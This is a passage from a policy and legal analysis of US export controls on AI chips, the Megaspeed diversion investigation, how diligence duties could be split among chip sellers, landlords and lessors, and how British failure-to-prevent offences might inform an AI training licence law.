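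This requirement applies regardless of what the seller knows. A seller that sends chips to a university in São Paulo without a licence violates it even if the university has no Chinese partners. In Iran Air v. Kugelman (1993), a federal appeals court held that the export law of the time allowed civil penalties without proof that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules.

The November rule thus combines two standards of liability. Strict liability for the destination is a fairly light burden, because an exporter can always find out which country its goods are going to. The exporter often can't find out who will log in to the machines a year later, and the rule requires knowledge before it is liable for those users. A law on AI licences could divide liability the same way, with strict liability for failing to look up a licence number and a knowledge standard for what the customer does with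 the chips.

### How much computing power the threshold allows

The TPP of a chip is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is processing. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. To get the total for a shipment, exporters add up the figures for all the chips, according to the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile. The threshold is therefore:

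12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The shell company's 40,000 chips would exceed the threshold about 53 times over. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach it, and by Nvidia's published speeds, roughly 200 of its B300s would be enough.

At 16-bit precision, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. With the 90 days and 40 percent utilisation from the first section, a customer at the threshold could perform:

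7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

Training at 8-bit precision might double that. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, or nine times as much. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a 2025 rule since rescinded, would have controlled exports of certain models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A customer at the November threshold would need more than ten years to reach that.

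The threshold is therefore far below what a frontier training run requires, but it isn't trivial. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At that rate, 758 H800s would take about five months. V3 was among the best open models when DeepSeek released it in December 2024, though it is well behind the frontier now.

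The threshold is low partly because BIS also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, which can take place on much smaller clusters than training. A rule aimed only at frontier training could set the threshold dozens of times higher and exempt far more customers.

Another difference from an AI licence is that the TPP threshold measures the capacity a customer can use at one time, whereas proposals for training licences usually count the total operations in a run. A company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend is over the export threshold, but one that rents 700 for three years is not, although it can do far more training. Capacity is easier for an operator to check because it appears in the contract before work begins. Counting total operations reflects how long the customer uses the chips, but the operator has to keep a running count.

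### The old opinions on cloud computing

For most of the cloud industry's history, the bureau said that renting out computing power was not an export. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in China that sent work to a server elsewhere received the results but not the server, so export law had no item to control.

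The November rule applies to the supply of chips and treats the remote customer as a reason to require a licence for that supply, so BIS doesn't have to call the rental itself an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old exemption without entirely overturning it.

This seems to leave a gap for data centers in the United States. If a provider in Texas buys chips in Texas and rents them to a Chinese company, nobody has exported the chips or transferred them within a foreign country. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled equipment, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

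#### Were the earlier rentals legal?

Lawyers also disagree about data centers that served Chinese companies before November. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", pointing out that exporters already needed a licence to supply chips "for" Chinese companies, wherever those companies were. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of past deployments "contestable".

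Operators can point out that the bureau had told them twice that providing computing power was not an export, and that they built data centers on that understanding. The House bill supports their argument, since there would have been less need to expand the bureau's powers if such rentals had already been illegal.

The government's best reply is that the opinions were about using computers remotely. They did not say that a data center could import 5,000 chips at a Chinese tenant's request and reserve them all for that tenant. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May that, since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply such chips to companies headquartered in China, even outside China. Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains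 that the partial withdrawal of the 2025 framework had made this requirement unclear.

But the May guidance refers to exports "to" such companies, while the November rule refers to exports "for" them. A tenant that ordered an entire building's worth of chips and has exclusive use of them looks much more like the real recipient of the original shipment than one that rents some of a cloud provider's chips for a month. Whether an old rental is lawful could therefore depend on its contract.

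The answer matters to operators deciding whether to apply for a licence before February. Their applications would presumably have to describe the service they already provide, which could give BIS evidence of a past violation if it believes the original supply was illegal. Some operators may quietly end the service instead, and the government would then know less about these data centers. The legislature could avoid this problem with a new AI licence by protecting operators from penalties for earlier training runs that they disclose during the transition.

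BIS announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that the bureau did not write. Operators will now depend on BIS to interpret wording it did not write, including passages that conflict with BIS's past advice.

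### The case for the rule

A Chinese developer can train a model on rented chips, so a ban on sales that permits unlimited rentals mainly changes where the chips are and who earns the rental income. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the hardware. Renting can even be easier than smuggling, because the customer gets working machines and a maintenance contract.

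BIS argues that large amounts of computing power could help China's military and intelligence services develop weapons, conduct cyberattacks and spread disinformation. BIS can't easily distinguish a civilian model from one with military uses, because the same model may serve both purposes. A rule based on where the customer is headquartered and the number of chips avoids this problem.

The policy is not entirely consistent. Since January 2026 the government has been willing to consider licences for selling chips such as the H200 to buyers in China, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sellers must meet conditions, including customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that these sales increase China's supply of powerful chips and are difficult to police. But the sales do at least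 go through a licensing process, which rentals abroad previously did not.

### The first weeks

The market had begun to tighten before the rule came out. In early November, Nvidia told cloud companies that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). One reaction was that the limit would "definitely hurt business". *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million.

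After the rule took effect, some sellers went much further, telling neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) that they would supply nothing if any of the computing power went to Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, attributes this to a CNBC report based on two people familiar with the matter. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026) also links the warnings to the new rule.

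Consider a data center with 10,000 H100s, outside the five countries with their own licence requirement, where one Chinese company rents some of the chips and everyone else is from elsewhere. The three policies would treat it as follows:

| What the Chinese company rents | November rule | Nvidia's own limit | Sellers' reported condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 chips to train a model | No licence needed | Allowed | Refused |
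| 4,000 chips for a shopping recommender | No licence needed | Allowed | Refused |
| 4,000 chips to train a model | Licence needed | Allowed | Refused |
| 6,000 chips to train a model | Licence needed | Refused | Refused |

The rule was meant to stop the last two rentals unless BIS approved them. Sellers who refuse these before anyone has applied for a licence may prevent some rentals that BIS would have allowed, but the rule does cover those customers. The first two rentals are lawful without the new licence, so refusing them is over-refusal.

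#### Why a seller would refuse lawful business

A seller deciding whether to supply a neocloud can't be sure that a customer using 500 chips for a recommender system won't later use more chips or put them to another use. If the seller asks, it may learn facts that later count as knowledge. "No Chinese customers" is a much simpler condition to put in a contract, and it matches the May 2025 red flag for cloud providers that cannot confirm they have no Chinese users. Some of the over-refusal may therefore come from the bureau's own guidance, which has no exception for small customers or harmless uses.

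A seller also loses little by refusing a customer when chips are scarce. In the first section's formula, M was the profit from a customer. If another buyer will take the same chips at nearly the same price, the seller gives up only the difference in profit between the two deals. If the first sale would bring $10 million in profit and the next buyer's would bring $9.9 million, M is effectively $100,000. With a possible loss of $1 billion, the refusal threshold then falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, so almost any doubt about the customer would be enough to justify refusal.

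When chips are plentiful, sellers will probably turn away fewer legitimate customers. Refusing a customer may leave a chip unsold, so sellers have more reason to check customers carefully. The same penalty could therefore cause little over-refusal in a weak market but a lot in a shortage.

#### What happened to the chips

Thousands of B300s have gone up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centers serving Chinese companies, according to Stan. Asian data centers have started looking for American customers. The rule's supporters would want this, because the chips are moving to other users instead of standing idle. But some of these chips may be ones that would have gone to small or exempt Chinese customers, and the reports do not count those separately.

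Rental prices for B300s fell by about 7 percent in a month. The new supply may have contributed, but the rule can't be the only cause, because Nvidia's earlier limit and a sharp fall in AI shares came in the same month. Cheaper rentals help start-ups in Europe or India, but they add to the difficulties of neoclouds that borrowed money to buy chips for Chinese tenants.

This evidence is less than three weeks old and does not show how many lawful customers lost access. The evidence for the ban on Chinese renters comes from two unnamed people, and the reports do not give the number of sellers that adopted it. Still, the evidence suggests that firms may respond to a threshold by staying well clear of it, and that private conditions can become stricter than the law before anyone has paid a penalty.

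Nvidia may now be collecting enough information to tell a Chinese customer renting 500 chips from one renting 5,000. Faisal cites a report in The Information that Nvidia has begun requiring neoclouds to list their customers, and each one's capacity needs, before it allocates chips. But if a customer on such a list later turns out to be a front for a Chinese developer, the seller holding the list will have to explain why it did not investigate that customer.

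## Megaspeed: dividing diligence among chip seller, lessor and landlord

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. US investigators are looking into whether it broke export controls and suspect that some of its chips went to China. Its suppliers, landlords and lenders now have to explain what they checked.

On paper, the chain began with Nvidia, which designed the chips. Aivres Systems, a Californian company, sold servers containing them to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. DayOne and other landlords provided space and power. The biggest customer on record was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. JPMorgan and Citigroup lent money to one of the landlords, Bridge Data Centres. It is still unclear who used the computing power.

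Most of these details come from Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025, which Reuters reviewed. The 110 entries add up to $13.3 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), but that total includes loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead or whether anyone obtained the required export licences.

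### What the authorities have established

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November that Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024 and that Justice was now leading a criminal one. They announced no charges against Megaspeed.

On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Officials will presume that they should refuse licences to supply these companies.

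Megaspeed says it conducted "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that the company has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

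Shipping an advanced chip to China without a licence is smuggling. Renting it to a Chinese company while it stays in Malaysia was widely considered legal before November, although the government now disputes some of those rentals. Megaspeed's internal records cover purchases and rentals but do not show hardware reaching China or reveal whether Chinese companies used the machines remotely, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

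### Nvidia's review

Megaspeed applied to become an Nvidia customer about three years ago. According to a congressional aide, it had no reported revenue, and an apparent shell company had taken it over days earlier. Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told two House committees on 2 December that "the diligence process did not find any red flags" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review*, 2026).

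His answer leaves open whether the reviewers missed these facts or knew them and considered them harmless. Under a knowledge standard, reviewers who never looked into the ownership were at worst careless, but any who saw that a shell company with no revenue wanted AI chips had reason to ask more questions. BIS did not publish its red flags for AI chips until May 2025, but its older general list already included customers with little or no business background.

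Nvidia later asked to inspect Megaspeed's Malaysian sites. Megaspeed refused, and Teter had it put on Nvidia's "no-sell" list in June 2025, a month after federal investigators had asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Teter said Nvidia did not tell the government about the decision. He also said he told Jensen Huang, the chief executive, "right away", but Huang testified that he was not immediately aware of it. Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed. A seller would normally keep anyone with such a tie away from decisions about the customer.

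Teter defended Nvidia's inability to track its chips by comparing them to Dell laptops and Toyota trucks, which can also end up anywhere. But data centers are arguably easier to find than laptops. Speedmatrix's records list 2,362 servers with H100 chips for $578 million, or about $245,000 each, and such servers need buildings with a great deal of power and cooling. Teter has a better argument about control, because a seller can stop future deliveries but can't switch off chips it has already sold.

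### An order placed after Nvidia stopped selling

Nvidia's refusal may not have stopped Megaspeed from buying Nvidia chips elsewhere. In July 2025, the month after Nvidia's decision not to sell, Speedmatrix ordered 249 of Nvidia's GB300 modules from Aivres for $804 million, one of the largest orders in the records. It is unclear whether Aivres delivered the modules or knew about Nvidia's decision.

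Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023. Neither company responded to Reuters. In December 2026, more than a year after the order, an Nvidia spokesperson said Nvidia had not finished vetting Aivres and had no plans to supply it, AsiaOne reported.

The records also list orders from Speedmatrix for 6,516 servers with H100 or H200 chips. If each server held the usual eight chips, the orders would total about 52,000, more than the 40,000 that the shell company in the first section wanted.

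### A customer that paid like a buyer

Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits by Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440. Both deposits come to about $3.45 million per system. Speedmatrix's July order from Aivres cost $3.2 million per module, or $3.8 million with additional components. If the systems were similar, Apex's deposits would have covered most of the hardware's cost.

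Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers, and one of Apex's agreements covers 2,248 "computing modules". The match may be a coincidence, but if these are the same machines, Speedmatrix was buying them for a particular customer.

*Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Speedmatrix pledged equipment to Apex as security in June 2024. The pledge was still active in November 2026. Culper Research, a short-seller that stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, has alleged that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. The deposits and the pledge fit that allegation, but a customer that pays billions in advance would want security anyway.

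A customer that funds the machines, reserves them for years and can claim them if the lessor defaults has much of what an owner has. A duty to check only the legal owner would cover Speedmatrix but not that customer.

### The landlords and their banks

Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian facilities in February 2026, after the US investigation began. DayOne kept Speedmatrix as a tenant for another nine months. It is now ending the contracts, according to *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today that cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. DayOne began contacting its lenders on 24 November, the day after the blacklisting, and told them it would complete the exit within 90 days.

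DayOne did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026), so its account of what it checked is missing. It must at least have known how much power it was renting out. Speedmatrix had 18 megawatts, enough for roughly 13,000 H100s at the 1.4 kilowatts each used in the previous section. That is about 17 times the threshold in the November export rule. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips would take about seven and a half months to perform 10^26 operations. DayOne could have worked this out without knowing who was using the machines.

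The blacklisting restricts supplies of American goods and technology to Speedmatrix, but does not expressly forbid anyone to rent it floor space. Landlords and lenders face more risk from a separate export rule, which prohibits storing, servicing or financing an item while knowing that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it, or is about to. Malaysia went further than the blacklist and advised data centers not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

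DayOne also had a commercial reason to act. Bloomberg's sources said that its plans for a US stock market listing are on hold, and that it would need to remove all links to Megaspeed before investors reconsidered.

The banks appear to have become stricter only after the trouble started. JPMorgan and Citigroup lent in 2025 to a data-center operator that did business with Megaspeed, according to The Information's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks*. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reported in November that the banks had added terms on US chip exports to their loan to Bridge. Bridge had removed Megaspeed by then, so the clause can only affect how it treats other tenants. Still, a bank can require a foreign landlord to investigate its tenants as a condition of a loan, even where US regulators have little power over the landlord.

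### What each firm can see

If Megaspeed's customer had been training a model without an AI licence, each supplier would have had different evidence:

| Firm | What it can see | What it usually can't see | How it can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | The first buyer and the size of the order | Later users, or whether the chips have moved | Stop future deliveries |
| Colocation host | Its tenant, the racks and their power use | The tenant's customers | Cut off power or access |
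| Bare-metal lessor | Its customer, the hardware and the hours of use | The software, or who rents from its customer | Take back the servers |
| Reseller | The end customer | Detailed usage, unless the operator shares it | Close the account |

A reseller may know the most about the customer but have little money to pay a penalty, while a chip seller such as Nvidia can pay one but knows little about what happens after the sale. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The estimate is uncertain because it rests partly on a mismatch in trade statistics that also cover ordinary servers. If it is even roughly right, a list of first buyers is a poor guide to where chips end up.

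The best firm to ask depends on what the authorities need to know. A lessor should know who is paying for the computing power, but a landlord is more likely to know whether the chips are still in the building. If Speedmatrix had removed 5,000 working H100s, for example, its power use would have fallen by about 7 megawatts. Nvidia could not get into the Malaysian sites, but the landlords presumably could.

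### Each firm checks its own customer

The simplest approach is to make each firm responsible only for the customers it has contracts with. The firm can ask those customers for documents and refuse to serve them if the documents are inadequate.

In the Megaspeed chain, Aivres and DayOne would both have checked Speedmatrix, while Speedmatrix would have checked Apex, a real company with a well-known parent. All three could have done these checks properly without asking who would end up using the chips. Checking Speedmatrix twice does little to catch a developer further along the chain, because only the firm that deals directly with the developer would be looking for it, and the developer may own that firm.

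Drafters can address this by requiring companies to pass information about users back up the chain. For example, the US rule of January 2026 on selling chips such as the H200 to China requires licence applications to list remote users. The exporter has to get the names from the buyer, because only the buyer knows whom it will give access to.

For AI licensing, such a list could give each large user's licence number, or its declaration that it will not train a model that needs a licence. The lessor would have to update the list when it took on a new customer, because a list written before the chips arrive soon goes out of date.

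Every extra firm that handles the list may introduce an error. If each of three firms passes on complete and accurate information 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, only about 73 percent of lists arrive intact. Lessors also have good reason to keep their customers' names from suppliers that may sell to their competitors. They could avoid both problems by sending the list straight to the licensing authority, which would tell the chip seller and landlord only whether it had received a valid list.

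### One firm answers for the whole chain

A legislature could instead make one firm responsible for identifying the final user and checking its licence. The authorities would know whom to pursue, and the customer would not have to answer the same questions four times.

The November export rule, § 744.24, shows how hard it is to name that firm. When a later rental counts as a transfer, the data center's "owner, operator" or "other party making the transfer" must get a licence. DayOne owned or controlled the building and Speedmatrix apparently owned the servers, so in ordinary language either could be the data center's owner or operator.

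The most natural reading is that the owner or operator needs a licence only if it makes the transfer. The duty would then fall on Speedmatrix, because DayOne could not transfer servers that belonged to its tenant. This reading also fits the Commerce Department's 2024 draft cloud rule, which included an example of a colocation host with no duty to report. But § 744.24 is unclear on this, and a cautious landlord might evict a tenant before finding out how BIS reads it.

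An AI licensing law could avoid the problem by naming the firm that contracts with the developer and controls its access to the chips. That firm can ask for the developer's licence, check usage against it and shut down the training run. If a reseller signs the contract but a cloud provider controls access, the cloud provider is usually the better choice, because it has the logs and is more likely to be able to pay.

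Speedmatrix would have been the named firm under this approach, and it may now have trouble staying in business. A law could therefore require lessors to post security in advance. Landlords already require security for rent. The Megaspeed records include a seven-year, $897 million lease with YTL DC South, another Malaysian landlord, that requires a $300 million bank guarantee. A similar guarantee to the licensing authority would remain available if the lessor dissolved, although it would also keep out small lessors that could not raise the money.

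If only one firm could be liable, the others would have little reason to look for problems. Megaspeed's refusal to let Nvidia inspect its sites was useful information for DayOne, Aivres and the government. A law that makes only one firm liable could still require the others to report such events to the authority.

### Every firm is liable

Joint liability would let the authority collect the full penalty from any firm in the chain. The firms could decide who finally pays through indemnities, which are contractual promises to cover another firm's losses. Suppliers could have to pay the penalty themselves if a reseller had too little capital to cover it, so they would have a reason to choose resellers carefully.

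An indemnity is worth no more than the firm giving it can pay. If DayOne faced a $1 billion penalty and had a full indemnity from a lessor with $200 million in assets, it would still lose at least $800 million. The indemnity might be worth much less than $200 million, because the lessor would probably be facing its own penalties and losing customers at the same time. Courts may also refuse to enforce an indemnity for a penalty if the indemnified firm broke the law deliberately.

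Landlords would be the first to refuse customers, because they earn so little from each chip. They would do so even though they know less about the customer than the lessor does. At the price in the YTL lease, 18 megawatts costs about $24 million a year, while the 13,000 H100s it can power would bring in about $225 million at $2 an hour each. If the landlord's annual profit were $10 million, the lessor's were $50 million and each faced a possible penalty of $1 billion, the landlord would refuse the customer once the chance of punishment exceeded 1 percent, but the lessor would accept a risk of up to 5 percent.

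If the law capped the landlord's liability at a year's rent, $24 million, the landlord would serve the customer unless the chance of punishment was above about 42 percent. A cap that low would prevent most over-refusal, but it would also give the landlord little reason to check anything. The law could remove the cap for a landlord that never identified its tenant, ignored a warning from the authority or knew that the training run was unlicensed.

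## Britain's failure-to-prevent offences and the adequate-procedures defence

Under the US export rules, the authorities usually have to show what a supplier knew about its customer. British bribery law puts more of the burden on the company. Once prosecutors prove that somebody acting for a company paid a bribe to win business for it, the company is guilty unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Parliament has since extended this approach to tax evasion and fraud, and a legislature could adapt it to unlicensed training.

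### How section 7 works

Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, headed *Failure of commercial organisations to prevent bribery*, applies when a person "associated with" a company bribes somebody to obtain business or a business advantage for it. An associated person is anyone who performs services for the company or on its behalf. Employees, agents and subsidiaries can qualify, and Stevens & Bolton's *The Bribery Act 2010* adds joint venture partners, and suppliers insofar as they provide services. Prosecutors must prove the bribe, but they need not charge the person who paid it or show that the company was careless.

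Before this, prosecutors generally had to prove that someone who counted as the company's "directing mind and will", typically a board-level executive, had committed the crime. According to Slaughter and May's *Global Investigations Bulletin* (2026), critics thought this was too hard to prove, especially for large companies that delegate decisions. At a multinational, the person arranging a bribe could be five levels below the board.

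The offence also covers foreign companies that do business in Britain, even when the bribe is paid abroad. A training offence with the same reach could apply to an American cloud provider with a London office, even if the unlicensed run took place in Malaysia.

### The six principles

The Act does not define "adequate procedures". The Ministry of Justice's *The Bribery Act 2010* (2011) instead sets out six principles, which the government's summary page, *Bribery Act 2010 guidance*, still lists. A compute operator could apply them to AI licences:

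| Principle | Against bribery | Against unlicensed training |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | More controls for a firm that sells through agents in corrupt countries | More checks on an order for 40,000 chips than on one for 40 |
| Top-level commitment | Directors forbid bribes and accept losing contracts | Directors let the licensing team overrule sales |
| Risk assessment | Which countries, agents and deals invite bribes? | Which customers could train a model that needs a licence? |
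| Due diligence | Investigate agents before hiring them | Investigate customers and resellers, and confirm licences |
| Communication and training | Teach staff to recognise a bribe | Teach sales staff and engineers the warning signs |
| Monitoring and review | Audit payments and update the rules | Compare metered use with the customer's declaration |

A company has to show that it was already following these principles before the bribe. Under the official wording that Willkie quotes, the procedures must be "clear, practical, accessible, effectively implemented and enforced". A lawyer preparing the defence would look for dated risk assessments, training records, files on each agent, and examples of deals the company turned down.

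### From "adequate" to "reasonable"

If the word "adequate" is read literally, no company could ever succeed with the defence. The defence matters only if somebody has paid a bribe, and a prosecutor can argue that adequate procedures would have stopped it.

Parliament avoided the word "adequate" in the Criminal Finances Act 2017, which made companies liable for failing to prevent their staff or agents from helping others evade tax. A company has a defence if it had the procedures that were "reasonable in all the circumstances" to expect, or if it was not reasonable to expect any. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 uses the same test for its offence of failure to prevent fraud, which came into force on 1 September 2025.

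A court applying this test asks what a sensible firm in the company's position would have done before the offence. The procedures may have been reasonable even if a clever employee got around them.

The House of Lords committee that reviewed the Bribery Act in 2019 considered changing "adequate" to "reasonable". It concluded that "adequate" already meant nothing stricter than "reasonable in all the circumstances", and recommended stating this in the official guidance. Parliament has not changed the wording. The difference may turn out to be small, but a new law should still use "reasonable", so that operators can tell from the statute whether they have a usable defence.

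#### When the client commits the crime

The tax offence resembles unlicensed training more closely than the bribery offence does. If a taxpayer evades tax and a bank employee deliberately helps, for example by hiding an account, the bank can be guilty of failing to prevent that help, even if it earned nothing from it. In an unlicensed training run, the developer would take the place of the taxpayer, and the operator's employee that of the bank employee.

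The fraud offence also covers some crimes that benefit clients. If a cloud provider's salesperson, trying to get chips for a customer, lied to the seller about who would use them, the provider could already be guilty under the 2023 Act. The Home Office's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), the official guidance on the offence, says that an employee's main motive can be selfish, and gives the example of one who mis-sells products to earn commission. The commission depends on the company making the sale, so a court can infer an intention to benefit the company.

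The fraud offence applies only to large organisations, defined as those that meet at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. A chip lessor with 40 staff could easily qualify on turnover and assets. A landlord earning only the $24 million a year estimated for Speedmatrix's 18 megawatts would fall below the turnover limit and, unless it belonged to a larger group, would probably have too few employees to qualify. Copying these conditions into an AI licensing law could therefore exempt a firm that hosts enough chips for a frontier training run. A threshold based on computing power would avoid this.

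The Home Office also warns that its guidance is not a safe harbour. A company that follows it strictly can still fail to establish the defence if it has overlooked a risk specific to its business.

### Skansen: the defence before a jury

Skansen Interiors refitted offices in and around London and had about 30 employees, who worked in a single open-plan room. In 2013 it won two contracts together worth £6 million, after a project manager at the firm running the tender had allegedly passed it inside information. Skansen paid him £10,000 for invoiced services that nobody had provided, and its managing director planned to pay him another £29,000. *The Jury is Out on Compliance*, by Qureshi, Fernandez and Wilkinson, gives the fullest account of the case. Their law firm defended Skansen.

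A new chief executive arrived in January 2014, became suspicious of the payments and ordered an investigation. He found that Skansen had no anti-bribery policy and introduced one. The managing director agreed to follow it, then tried to make the £29,000 payment a few days later. Skansen stopped the payment and dismissed him. Prosecutors charged the company even though it had reported the matter to the police and handed over documents, including some it could perhaps have kept confidential.

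At the trial in 2018, Skansen argued that a small local firm did not need elaborate controls. Its policies told staff to behave honestly, one policy was displayed on the office wall, and several people had to approve each invoice. The prosecution replied that there were few records of any effort to prevent bribery. Nobody had checked that staff read the policies, nobody was in charge of compliance, and the company had done nothing in response to the Bribery Act. The jury convicted the company. Skansen had been dormant since 2014 and had no assets, so the judge could impose only an absolute discharge, which carries no punishment.

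Juries do not give reasons, so other companies cannot tell which missing measure mattered, or whether any one of them would have been enough. Clifford Chance's *First contested prosecution for failure to prevent bribery* (2018) noted that the case left most questions about the defence unanswered. Ashurst's *Section 7 failure to prevent bribery offence* inferred a "high bar" from the prosecution's arguments and from later comments by a senior official at the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major bribery cases. Barry and Richard (2018), in *Killing a corpse and a shot in the foot*, doubted that the case set any precedent and rejected the idea that it was a lesson in writing stronger policies.

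Skansen's accounts team queried how the invoices had been recorded, but senior managers told them to move the payments to an unrelated cost code. The managing director was also willing to break the new policy within days of accepting it, and the £29,000 payment failed because he now had a boss who was looking into it. A compute operator whose sales director can overrule the licensing team has the same weakness, however good its written procedures are.

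### Why so few cases test the defence

Most companies accused under section 7 plead guilty or settle. In 2022 a London court sentenced three contractors that had bribed a manager at Coca-Cola's British bottling business. Marion's *Falling flat* reports that none of them could use the defence. Two had no anti-bribery policy. The third, Boulting Group, had policies on its intranet, but prosecutors said it "only paid lip service to them" and had not trained its staff. The prosecutors cited a training course it introduced in 2014 as evidence of what had been missing before. The court fined Boulting £500,000 and the other two £70,000 each.

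Large companies often obtain a deferred prosecution agreement, in which the prosecutor suspends the case while the company pays a penalty, cooperates and reforms. A judge has to approve the terms. HSF Kramer's *Ultra Electronics DPA* counts 14 of these agreements with the SFO since 2014, not all of them for bribery. In a section 7 settlement, the company accepts that its procedures were inadequate, so nobody has to decide which procedures would have been adequate.

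The most recent was with Ultra Electronics, a British defence company, in May 2026. It agreed to a penalty of about £10 million, plus £4.8 million in costs, over bribery connected with contracts in Oman and Algeria, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier*. Ultra had anti-bribery policies, but according to HSF Kramer's account, the documents were generic and employees skipped forms. The company had no formal process for assessing bribery risks, and its policies wrongly classed some countries as low-risk, so it did not investigate its Algerian agents thoroughly enough. Ultra's partial efforts did not reduce its culpability when the penalty was set.

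Spotlight on Corruption's *SFO secures £15 million bribery settlement with UK defence company Ultra Electronics* (2026) welcomed the settlement but argued that big defence companies could treat such sums as a cost of doing business. Ultra, however, had not profited from the contracts. It reported a £31.8 million loss on the Omani project in its 2014 accounts and never won the Algerian work.

Ultra also had a strong reason to avoid a trial, because it supplies the British government and its allies, and a conviction could have led to its exclusion from public contracts. Many large companies are in a similar position. They can afford the most thorough procedures and probably have the best chance of showing a court what a good programme looks like, but they also have the most to lose if a jury rejects the defence.

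#### The next trial and the newer rules

A trial due in June 2027 may provide more guidance (Coyle, *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims*, 2025). The SFO has charged United Insurance Brokers, a London firm, over bribes that its American intermediaries allegedly paid to officials in Ecuador. Clifford Chance's *Prosecution for failure to prevent bribery may bring further clarity* (2025) puts the alleged bribes at about $3 million, and the Serious Fraud Office's *UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent bribery* values the related reinsurance contracts at $38 million. It would be the SFO's first section 7 case before a jury, as other authorities handled Skansen. If the broker relies on the defence, the jury would have to consider how well a firm must supervise intermediaries in another country. A cloud provider might face a similar question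 about its resellers.

Prosecutors updated their joint guidance on corporate cases in 2025 to take account of the fraud offence (Slaughter and May, *Global Investigations Bulletin*, 2025). In November 2026 the SFO published further guidance for companies that report themselves, including an email route to its general counsel (Prickett, *UK SFO strengthens guidance on corporate self-reporting for fraud, bribery, and corruption*, 2026). The more these policies encourage companies to confess and settle, the fewer trials there will be to clarify the defence. As of December 2026, prosecutors do not appear to have brought a case under the fraud offence, though it covers only conduct since September 2025.

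Another new law makes the defence less useful. Since 29 June 2026, the Crime and Policing Act has made a company guilty of any crime that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, and Slaughter and May point out that good procedures are no defence. "Senior manager" covers people who play a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, so it can include a regional or operational head who is not on the board.

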